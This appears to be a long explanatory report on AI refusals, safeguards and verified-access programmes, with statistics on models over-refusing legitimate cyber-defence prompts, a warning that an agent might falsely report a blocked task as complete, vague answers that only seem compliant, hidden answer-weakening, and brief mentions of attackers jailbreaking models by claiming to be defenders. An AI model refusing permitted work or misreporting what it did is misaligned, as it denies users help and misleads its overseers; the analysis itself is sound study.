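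These accounts don't show how common refusals are. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured them using 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts served legitimate defence. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, and counted vague, generic help as a refusal.

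| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Stating that the work was authorised | 21.8% |
| The same tasks, reworded to leave that out | 13.7% |

The models most often refused some of the most important work. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused no requests to analyse logs, but models two years newer blocked Hugging Face from doing that task. This may be because Hugging Face's log was full of real attack commands.

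Users who honestly explained that they had permission were refused more often than users who left the explanation out. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, because attackers often claim permission falsely. Judging from the published rates, only about 130 prompts contained such a statement, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, legitimate users learn to conceal their purpose, and the safeguard then has less information about their requests.

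A person whose request is blocked can rephrase it and try again, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated defensive agent may fail and could even report the task as complete.

Claude refused 19.5% of the requests and Llama, the open-weight model, refused 6.6%, so a student who switched from Claude to Llama would have had about a third as many refusals. But the study only measured how the models answered prompts that students had already written. It didn't track whether students reworded a refused request, changed models or gave up.

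### Do refusals drive users to open-weight models?

Hugging Face and Ng's team switched because of refusals. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions a developer who said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. These few accounts come mostly from people with a stake in open models or a public argument to make. Users who accepted the fallback had little reason to write about it.

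Spending data cover many more users, but they don't isolate the effect of refusals. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, describes a shift towards open models and gives price as a reason. In the article, the economist Ara Kharazian argues that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. At launch, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. A company that moved to GLM 5.2 that summer might have wanted to save money, keep its data in-house, avoid refusals or do all three.

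Anthropic could separate these motives better than outsiders can. The August revision removed most biology fallbacks at once without changing the price. If refusals had been driving people away, use of Fable 5 after 7 August should have grown more among health and biology users than among other users. Anthropic has published no such comparison, and there seems to be no public study of what Fable 5's users did after a fallback.

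The available evidence shows that skilled teams with urgent work and their own hardware will switch to another model, and can do so quickly. It doesn't show what share of blocked users they make up. A nurse or a student is much less likely to run a large model at home, and may just accept the weaker answer.

### When blocking an expert is worth the cost

Anthropic accepted that its biology safeguards would frustrate legitimate users, but argued that misuse could be catastrophic. This argument can be strong under Herley's test for security advice, which is that the burden of a precaution should be smaller than the harm it prevents. Suppose a wide safety margin blocks 10 million harmless questions a year and each block wastes 5 dollars' worth of the user's time, for a total of 50 million dollars. If an engineered epidemic would do a trillion dollars of damage, the margin is worth having as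 long as it lowers the yearly probability of one by at least 1 in 20,000.

The prospect of a large enough disaster can justify almost any safeguard on paper, so the case for extra blocking depends on how much it reduces the risk. Anthropic has published no estimate of that reduction. The relevant comparison is with a narrower classifier rather than no classifier, so blocking high-school biology helps only if the broader one stops jailbreaks or disguised requests that the narrower one would miss.

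The case is stronger in biology than in much of cybersecurity, because Anthropic believes that Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic bases this concern partly on an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5 to devise a defence for rice against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist produced better plans than all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Six teams are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the model could make up for missing expertise, which would also help an attacker.

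In cybersecurity, attackers already have a capable alternative in GLM 5.2, with the same freedom that helped Hugging Face's responders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers got past the model's limits with very simple jailbreaks, such as saying they wanted to protect their company. Unlike a hacker whom OpenAI catches using ChatGPT, someone who runs GLM 5.2 on their own computer can't be banned.

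David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, concluded from the Hugging Face incident that American companies shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese models do freely. That is a reasonable objection to blocking routine work, but it doesn't apply to tasks that only the strongest models can do, where a classifier still withholds something from attackers. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks similarly treats a jailbreak as less serious if existing tools offer the same ability.

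Developers also have a practical reason to distrust people who say they are defenders. Soni and Singh report for Reuters that attackers in recent AI-assisted break-ins had tricked models by presenting their work as legitimate defence. A model that accepted every such claim would have helped both Hugging Face and those attackers.

Some of the people Fable 5 blocked accept strict limits at first. Suiche, who had complained about the secure-code refusals, says in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that it is better to block too many people at first and relax the limits later. His argument depends on the developer actually relaxing them. Anthropic did so for everyday biology questions within two months, but professional biologists are still waiting for a general-access Fable model they can use for research. Any delay this causes in developing treatments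 should also count against strict initial limits.

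## How should a model refuse or limit its help?

Hugging Face's responders knew immediately that the commercial models wouldn't analyse their attack log, so they could switch to one that would. Users have less to go on when a model gives a vague answer or a deliberately poor one. Developers can limit a model's help in several ways:

| Form of limit | What the user gets | Can the user tell? | What a legitimate user can do next |
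|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Nothing | Yes, but not why | Guess at a rewording |
| Refusal with reasons | An explanation | Yes | Supply missing context |
| Redirection | An offer of help with something safer | Yes | Take the offer or go elsewhere |
| Partial compliance | A general answer without the details that could do harm | Only if the answer mentions the omission | Look for the details elsewhere |
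| Visible fallback | An answer from a weaker model | Yes | Check the answer or try another provider |
| Unannounced weakening | A worse answer | No | Nothing, until they notice a problem |

### Which refusals people mind least

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot answers each. The questions looked harmless, and the researchers gave participants a motive for asking each one. For example, someone asking for classic jokes imagined being either a humorist compiling a light-hearted book or someone who wanted to offend others with them. Every participant played both well-meaning and malicious roles.

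GPT-4o had written the answers in advance. Each participant saw four full answers and four refusals: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection and partial compliance. After each answer, they rated, among other things, how helpful it was, how frustrating it was and how willing they were to use the chatbot again.

Every kind of refusal scored worse than a full answer, and flat refusals scored worst. Partial compliance lowered positive measures, such as satisfaction, less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave reasons scored between these two, as did redirections, but giving reasons scored slightly higher, especially on transparency.

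Participants gave almost the same ratings overall whatever motive they had to imagine. Their ratings depended most on whether the answer matched their expectations. They also preferred full answers when playing someone with bad intentions, so a developer can't choose a safeguard by popularity alone.

Zheng and colleagues then tested nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the models used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. Training may partly explain this. Developers often use a reward model to score a model's answers during training, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. Of the six reward models and automated judges in the study, several gave flat refusals the highest score when the user's motive was malicious. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusals.

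The study measured people's immediate impressions of single answers, not what they did next, so it can't show whether partial compliance leads fewer people to reword their requests or change tools. The closest measure is willingness to use the chatbot again, which is only a stated intention. Participants were also playing a role, and a person who doesn't need the information loses little from a vague answer. The researchers screened all the answers to make sure they were harmless, so the study also can't show how reliably partial compliance withholds dangerous details.

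The partially compliant answers were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. Zheng and colleagues call this an "illusion of compliance". Someone who relies on such an answer at work may discover the gap only later. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly gave answers that implied some cooperation but didn't do what the user had asked. A short note about what the model has left out would avoid this problem, though it might make the answer less popular.

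### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers when full ones would be dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called safe-completion training. OpenAI had previously trained its models to either answer fully or refuse, depending on whether the request looked malicious.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the older method with two versions of a question about igniting firework material from a distance. Both versions asked for the same information, but OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the one that sounded like a technical exercise and refused the blunter one. An attacker only has to find wording that works, while an honest user who asks bluntly gets no help.

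In the first of two stages of safe-completion training, the model learns from examples to answer harmless questions in full, give general guidance on restricted subjects, and refuse when it can't safely answer any part of the question. A refusal should include a brief reason and, where possible, an alternative.

In the second stage, the model tries out answers and receives a score for each:

reward = h × s

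Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by offering useful alternatives and explaining a refusal well. With invented scores, four answers to a risky question might compare like this:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
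| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same explanation with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Because the formula multiplies the two scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. But the last row shows that an answer with a mild violation can earn more than a completely safe one if the violation adds enough helpfulness. How often this happens depends on how steeply the safety score falls for small violations.

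OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user was asking for instructions, but now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe common car theft methods in broad terms, but not in enough detail to use. The user's intent still matters when they announce a plan to do harm. The model should then refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

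To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on sensitive subjects. The safe-completion model was safer than the other on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially on malicious requests, where they scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale. A flat refusal scores 1 on that scale and general safety advice scores 2, so a gain of this size doesn't mean that malicious users got what they wanted.

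Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 of the prompts. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model in 30%.

GPT-5 improved on o3 by a wider margin, but the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. A grading model rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

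OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, and the results have several weaknesses. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. The helpfulness scores cover only safe answers, so they compare the two models on partly different sets of questions. The graders assessed each answer separately, so the tests did not measure whether an attacker could combine several general answers into something dangerous.

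Safe completion can also give legitimate users less help. GPT-5 withheld the figures that o3 had given for the firework question and pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A licensed display operator would find that less useful than o3's full answer, though more useful than a flat refusal.

But if the method works as intended, rewording a request should matter less, because the same details are risky no matter how politely or technically someone asks for them. Honest users would then have less reason to hide their purpose, which the student defenders in the study by Campbell and colleagues might have learned to do.

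Other researchers are trying to improve refusals rather than replace them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the wording of the refusal towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### What a refusal tells the user

Models now usually give a reason when they refuse, and it is most often a moral or legal one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 responses. The models refused 77% of the time and complied fully 17% of the time. Their refusals gave these reasons:

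| Reason given | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| The provider's rules forbid it | 6% |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have also largely stopped apologising when they refuse. Those released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 4% or fewer.

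Only 4% of all responses were partial compliance, but Li and colleagues defined this more narrowly than Zheng and colleagues, counting only responses that delivered part of what the user had asked for. Of the refusals, 39% included some substantive alternative help, which is closer to what safe-completion training encourages.

Moral criticism may suit a request for help with a violent crime. It is much harder to justify when the model has misjudged the user, because it accuses an innocent person of asking for something wrong. Even among refusals about suicide and self-harm, about 40% included criticism of the request. Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude towards people in distress. However, they studied only the models' words, not how users react to them.

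Legitimate users can act on a model's reason for refusing or limiting help only if that reason is specific and true. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of 14 text and image generators. It also analysed 130 Reddit discussions, with 3,839 comments, about blocked stories, pictures and other creative work on six of these tools.

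Users often praised the tools for blocking pornography, scams and hate speech. But they complained about unclear explanations for five of the six tools, and about false positives for five. One user said an image generator rejected the word "headshot" in a request for a portrait, presumably because the word can also refer to a shooting. Some people asked the chatbot why it had blocked them and got a made-up reason. One of them suggested that the chatbot may not have access to the real reason, since a separate filter can decide what to block.

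Users who don't know what went wrong have to experiment. One described redoing a message ten times to find the words that set off the filter, which used up much of their message allowance. Another got so many warnings about harmless requests that they became afraid to try new ideas and eventually stopped using the tool.

The 14 tools' policies offered users little help. All of them prohibited getting around restrictions, yet DreamStudio advised users unhappy with a blurred image to try a different prompt. Only five policies clearly described a way to appeal without going to court, and most of these appeals were for restricted accounts, not blocked requests.

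People with complaints are more likely to post on Reddit, so the discussions can't show how common these problems are. They are still a reason for a provider not to treat every reworded request as an attempt to defeat its safeguards.

The University of Chicago's summary of the study lists several remedies, including replacing some blocks with warnings, giving more useful feedback and being more open about banned terms. Publishing those terms would help the person who wanted a headshot avoid a block, but it would also show people with worse intentions which words to avoid. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it decided whether to tell users about one of Fable 5's safeguards.

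### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Fable 5's cybersecurity or biology classifiers sent a request to a weaker model, the user was told. For requests about frontier model development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models, Anthropic at launch had Fable 5 answer less effectively. Anthropic wrote in the original system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

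Anthropic listed several ways to weaken the answers, including altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and retraining a small part of its parameters. It said early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning.

The company worried that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore the ban.

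Anthropic expected the 0.03% of traffic affected by these limits to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That overall percentage may understate the effect on those organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the limits would have weakened 30% of the answers they received. AI developers probably use the model more than average, which would make this share smaller.

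Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others.

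Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the model would perform worse for people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said the limits wouldn't affect the vast majority of coding work. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer couldn't check whether the safeguard had caused it.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release but kept the restriction itself. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, as in biology and cybersecurity. Developers who connected their own software would get a reason for a refusal.

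### The case for hiding a limit, and the case against

Anthropic gave a practical reason for originally hiding the limit, in an explanation that Willison reproduces. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. An attacker learns from each notice that the last attempt failed, and can keep editing the request until the notices stop. A hidden limit gives no such signal. Anthropic said that it could therefore aim the safeguard at a narrower set of requests and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

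Making the limit visible may have increased the number of harmless requests it affects. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but its statement included no figures.

A hidden false positive is worse for the person it affects, though. Someone who sees a notice can reword the request, complain or use another model, while someone who doesn't may spend hours looking for a fault in their own work. Users also can't report mistakes they don't know about, so the provider learns less about its errors.

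Users may also come to doubt answers that the safeguard didn't affect. Suppose it weakens 20 of an engineer's 1,000 answers, and 10% of the other 980 are poor for ordinary reasons. The engineer then has reason to suspect all 118 poor answers, though the safeguard caused only 20 of them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, made this objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert could no longer trust Fable 5 for professional work on AI models, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier as it had in other fields.

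Hiding the limit may not have worked well against its main targets. A company that can train a frontier model can probably also afford to run the same tasks on several models to check whether one does unusually badly. An independent researcher is less likely to have the time or money to do that.

Critics disagreed about how much the reversal had solved. TheZvi thought Anthropic could legitimately keep its model from helping rivals, and that its serious mistake was not telling users. Willison welcomed the visible notices but would have preferred no restriction at all. Lambert accepted that the change dealt with a major concern but said it didn't fully repair trust. A provider can replace a hidden safeguard within days, but users may still reasonably wonder whether it will hide the next one.

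### Telling users that an older model has answered

When OpenAI suspects that someone is misusing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity, it sends their requests to the older GPT-5.2 instead. OpenAI described this policy on a public page for developers, but at first only an early test version of its command-line tool told users when the switch happened. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other apps within days. Developers who connected their own software could see in their logs which model had responded.

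Anthropic had intended to keep Fable 5's limits on AI development hidden in each conversation, whereas OpenAI hadn't finished adding its notices. Until it did, the effect on some users was similar. A programmer could choose GPT-5.3-Codex, receive an answer from GPT-5.2 and blame GPT-5.3-Codex for the older model's mistakes.

Notices were particularly important because OpenAI's checks applied to accounts, so a few suspicious-looking requests could affect a programmer's later, unrelated work. The programmer then had to join a verification programme to regain full access. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, which would limit a false positive to the request that caused it. It also asked users to report mistaken rerouting through a feedback command, but a programmer who hadn't seen a notice would have had little reason to use it.

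## Can checking who the user is spare legitimate users the cost?

Programmers whom OpenAI rerouted from GPT-5.3-Codex could get the model back by joining a verified access programme. In such a programme, a provider checks who its users are and what they do, then loosens its safeguards for those it approves. Verified access can prevent most false positives with little loss of protection, but only if most legitimate users can join and few attackers can.

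### What identity adds

Even a very precise classifier can't tell a defender from an attacker when both send the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The text doesn't show who owns the code or what the user will do next.

A passport, a registered company or a public record of security work is harder to fake than a stated purpose, so the provider can rely on it more. It also identifies a person or company the provider can hold responsible if something goes wrong.

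Checking who the user is could prevent many harmless requests from being blocked, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests on a sensitive subject, 100 of them malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones would stop 95 malicious requests and block 49,995 harmless ones.

Now suppose that verified users send 80% of the harmless requests and the provider exempts them from the classifier. That leaves 199,980 harmless requests to check, and the classifier blocks 9,999 of them. If 5% of the malicious requests come through verified accounts, the classifier checks the other 95 and stops about 90. The provider avoids 39,996 false positives and misses about 5 more malicious requests. To avoid as many false positives without checking identities, the provider would need a classifier with a false positive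 rate of 1% instead of 5%.

The result depends on who gets verified:

| Harmless requests from verified users | Malicious requests through verified accounts | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 49,995 | 95 |
| 80% | 5% | 9,999 | About 90 |
| 20% | 5% | 39,996 | About 90 |
| 80% | 50% | 9,999 | About 48 |

If joining is so difficult that verified users send only 20% of the harmless requests, most of the false positives remain. Much of the protection disappears if attackers steal verified accounts or qualify for their own. Exempt accounts also give attackers more reason to try, so a provider can't assume the 5% will stay at 5%.

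Exempting verified users from the classifier doesn't help unverified users, whose harmless requests each still have a 5% chance of being blocked. It could also make them worse off. The share of malicious requests among those the classifier checks rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,100, which gives the provider a reason to make the classifier stricter.

The example is simplified because it exempts verified users completely. OpenAI and Anthropic don't, so they still stop some misuse by verified users and still block some of their legitimate work.

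### OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. In April, TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reported that the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. At the time, Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview, then its strongest model for cybersecurity, to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

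OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answer to one request changed with the user's level of access. The user asked for a working exploit for a published vulnerability, which defenders use to check that a fix works. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user or offered something safer, such as a tool to detect vulnerable versions, but for a verified user it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on.

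Even for the verified user, GPT-5.5 would not test the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, wrote software to do that. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. Verification therefore gave users access to abilities that the ordinary model largely had already.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most security teams, whose work includes analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking fixes. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Individual adults can apply for Blue, but only organisations can get Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended work and the risks, and may ask about an organisation's security expertise.

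GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less for users approved for Blue, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra refuses less only for users approved for Red. An independent researcher can therefore pass OpenAI's checks for Blue and still face the standard limits on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Neither tier removes all refusals. In May, OpenAI said it would continue to block verified users from stealing passwords, deploying malicious software and attacking other people's systems. Approved users also have to turn on the looser limits themselves and may not use them in products for customers.

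### Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers

Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that replaced it:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
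| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a selfie. Organisations also provide their registration details and confirm that they protect their accounts. For Red Team Access, a security testing firm needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence can still apply if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent test report, contract or client reference with the confidential parts removed.

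Every tier includes recent Opus and Sonnet models and Mythos 5.2, the counterpart of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Anthropic offers individuals more than OpenAI does, because even the lowest tier loosens the limits on Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity.

Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and any request with a stated malicious intent. It warns that approved users may sometimes find permitted work blocked. A firm that works for clients also needs separate approval for each service it offers.

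These rules also create burdens. In the two upper tiers, every administrator of an organisation's developer account counts towards the limit on users. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its teams lose access until it complies again. A large company can assign someone to manage this, but a three-person firm may find the paperwork more trouble than the refusals.

### Access for biologists

The providers are more cautious in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organisations, which must prove their identity and show that the proposed research fits their mission. Approved uses include developing vaccines and drugs, public health work and supervised teaching. Organisations must also appoint someone to monitor for insider threats, and they must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offers for the most advanced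 life-science research, requires a separate application.

In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. The program gives selected institutions that already have contracts with the company more detailed answers on subjects that could be used for good or harm, but still blocks anything associated with weapons.

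Anthropic promised biologists a similar route in August. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as more permissive for biology. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to "vetted organizations" through the two verification programmes. The cybersecurity programme doesn't loosen the biology safeguards, so a team working in both fields needs approval from both programmes.

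The worked example helps explain why biology needs stricter checks. Avoiding 39,996 false positives may justify missing 5 more malicious requests if the worst outcome is a break-in that a company can repair, but it may not if one of those five helps someone start an epidemic.

Neither company appears to have published how many people apply to any of these programmes or how many it turns down.

### Who is left out

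Independent researchers can join only the lower cybersecurity tiers, and some have trouble joining even those. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user who ran Claude through Cursor asked how to apply and was told that enterprise teams could, but people on individual plans could not. Individuals can now apply to Anthropic directly, but they need a paid Anthropic account, and the approval doesn't carry over to their other accounts.

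Adult students can apply for the lower tiers too, though Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out student cards as proof of identity. They may have more trouble describing their security work if they have not done any yet. A biology student needs a university that is willing to apply to OpenAI and supervise the work.

Foreign users also face a political risk. In June, Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview included 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Later that month, US export controls barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, regardless of their credentials. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it had restored access for some US organisations.

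The companies reply that most people don't need verification. For example, anyone with an ordinary account can use Claude to review code or fix known flaws. OpenAI says its programme should reflect "the breadth of the people and organizations" doing defensive work. Both companies fund some smaller defenders. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for using its models, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software. But credits are of little use to people whose requests the model still refuses.

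### Delay, privacy and stolen accounts

Even a two-day wait is too long for a company under attack, as Hugging Face was in July. Some approvals are faster. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security website, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, but a company can't count on that in an emergency. Organisations can avoid the problem by applying before they need access. Anthropic gives qualified Red Team applicants the lower tier while they wait.

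Verification also requires people to give personal data, which may put off those who work under a pseudonym. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie, and by contract can use them only for verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Members must usually also let Anthropic retain their data, although some organisations are exempt and Anthropic plans to let others store the data themselves.

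A stolen account gives an attacker the victim's looser limits. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview in the spring partly through a contractor's access, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*. OpenAI and Anthropic have made such theft harder by requiring some users to have logins that resist phishing. OpenAI began requiring them in June for individuals who use its most permissive models. Anthropic already requires them for its higher tiers and will require them for Defense Access from 15 December 2026. These logins do not stop employees from misusing their own accounts.

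Credentials also don't prove good intentions. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* reports that Anthropic stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. A Reuters story in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, is more cautious, saying that Anthropic found examples where its systems could have been used towards developing such weapons, and that some people were sceptical. If Engadget's account is right, a check that confirmed only that applicants were scientists would have let these people through. That is a good reason to keep monitoring verified users and blocking the most dangerous requests.

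### Companies as gatekeepers

Verified access also gives AI companies power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now compete on access to models too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of OpenAI's Astra model.

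One of OpenAI's criteria is the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This measures how useful an applicant is rather than how trustworthy, and it probably favours large companies over an honest researcher working alone. OpenAI also sells security products, so it may be deciding how much its competitors can do with its models.

Anthropic accepts accreditations from professional bodies as evidence in applications for Red Team Access, and the US government helps it review applications for the highest tier, but Anthropic makes the final decision. Applicants it turns down can try again after seven days. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

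### Does verification stop people from switching?

No public study appears to have tested whether verified users are less likely to move to other tools. There is some anecdotal evidence that refusals drive people away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. His business benefits when customers use several models, and his comment doesn't show that verification would have kept his users on Claude.

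There is reason to expect that checking who users are would keep some legitimate users from leaving. OpenAI's refusal message in May told users how to join its programme, which gave them another option when they might have opened a rival's product. The queue for Red Team Access shows that many organisations think applying is worth the effort. But the queue includes only organisations that chose to apply, not those that had already moved to an open-weight model.

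Anthropic could use the delays to measure the effect. It could compare organisations it approved quickly with similar ones still waiting, check whether use of Claude fell further among those waiting, and ask the organisations that used it less what they did instead.

Unlike verification, a more precise classifier helps people who never apply to be verified. Axios reported that Anthropic's September update could reduce cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users. If a similar improvement cut the false positives in the worked example by 60%, they would fall from 49,995 to 19,998 without any identity checks. Exempting verified users as well would reduce them to about 4,000.

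## Why do employees use AI tools their employer forbids?

Employers also limit which AI tools their staff may use and what information may go into them. In 2023, for example, Samsung banned generative AI tools after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot (Canale and Soulis, *Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026).

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. The term comes from "shadow IT", meaning software or hardware that staff adopt without the IT department's approval. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies of shadow IT, which concluded that the executives in charge of IT vastly underestimate it. Most employees who use shadow IT just want to get their work done.

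Shadow AI used to mean pasting text into a chatbot, which exposes only the text. It now includes agents that run on a work laptop with the employee's privileges, so they can open any file the employee can.

### Three kinds of behaviour

Surveys of shadow AI often group together three behaviors: using AI where the employer has no rule or none the employee knows of, using AI despite a known rule against it, and entering confidential data into a public tool, whatever the rules are.

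Breaking an AI rule and leaking data can occur separately. A bank clerk who asks a banned chatbot to explain a spreadsheet formula breaks the rule but leaks nothing. A clerk at a bank with no AI policy may paste a customer's account history into the same chatbot without breaking any rule about AI, even though this is worse for the customer than the formula question.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked about all three in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The consulting firm KPMG partly funded the survey, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), before agents were widely used.

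In an anonymous survey, 44% of employees who used AI at work said they had broken their employer's policies or guidelines in doing so, and 48% said they had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. Also, 57% had hidden their use or presented AI-generated work as their own, and 56% had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to. These figures include people who had done so only rarely. Some respondents probably still concealed what they had done.

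Only 40% of employees said their employer had a policy on generative AI, and most of those policies guided its use instead of banning it. The first two columns of figures below come from the study. The last is calculated on the assumption that AI users are spread across the four groups in the same way as employees in general.

| Employer's policy on generative AI | Share of employees | AI users who admit breaking rules | Share of all who admit it |
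|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 6% | 67% | About 9% |
| Guidance on how to use it | 34% | 56% | About 43% |
| None | 41% | 33% | About 31% |
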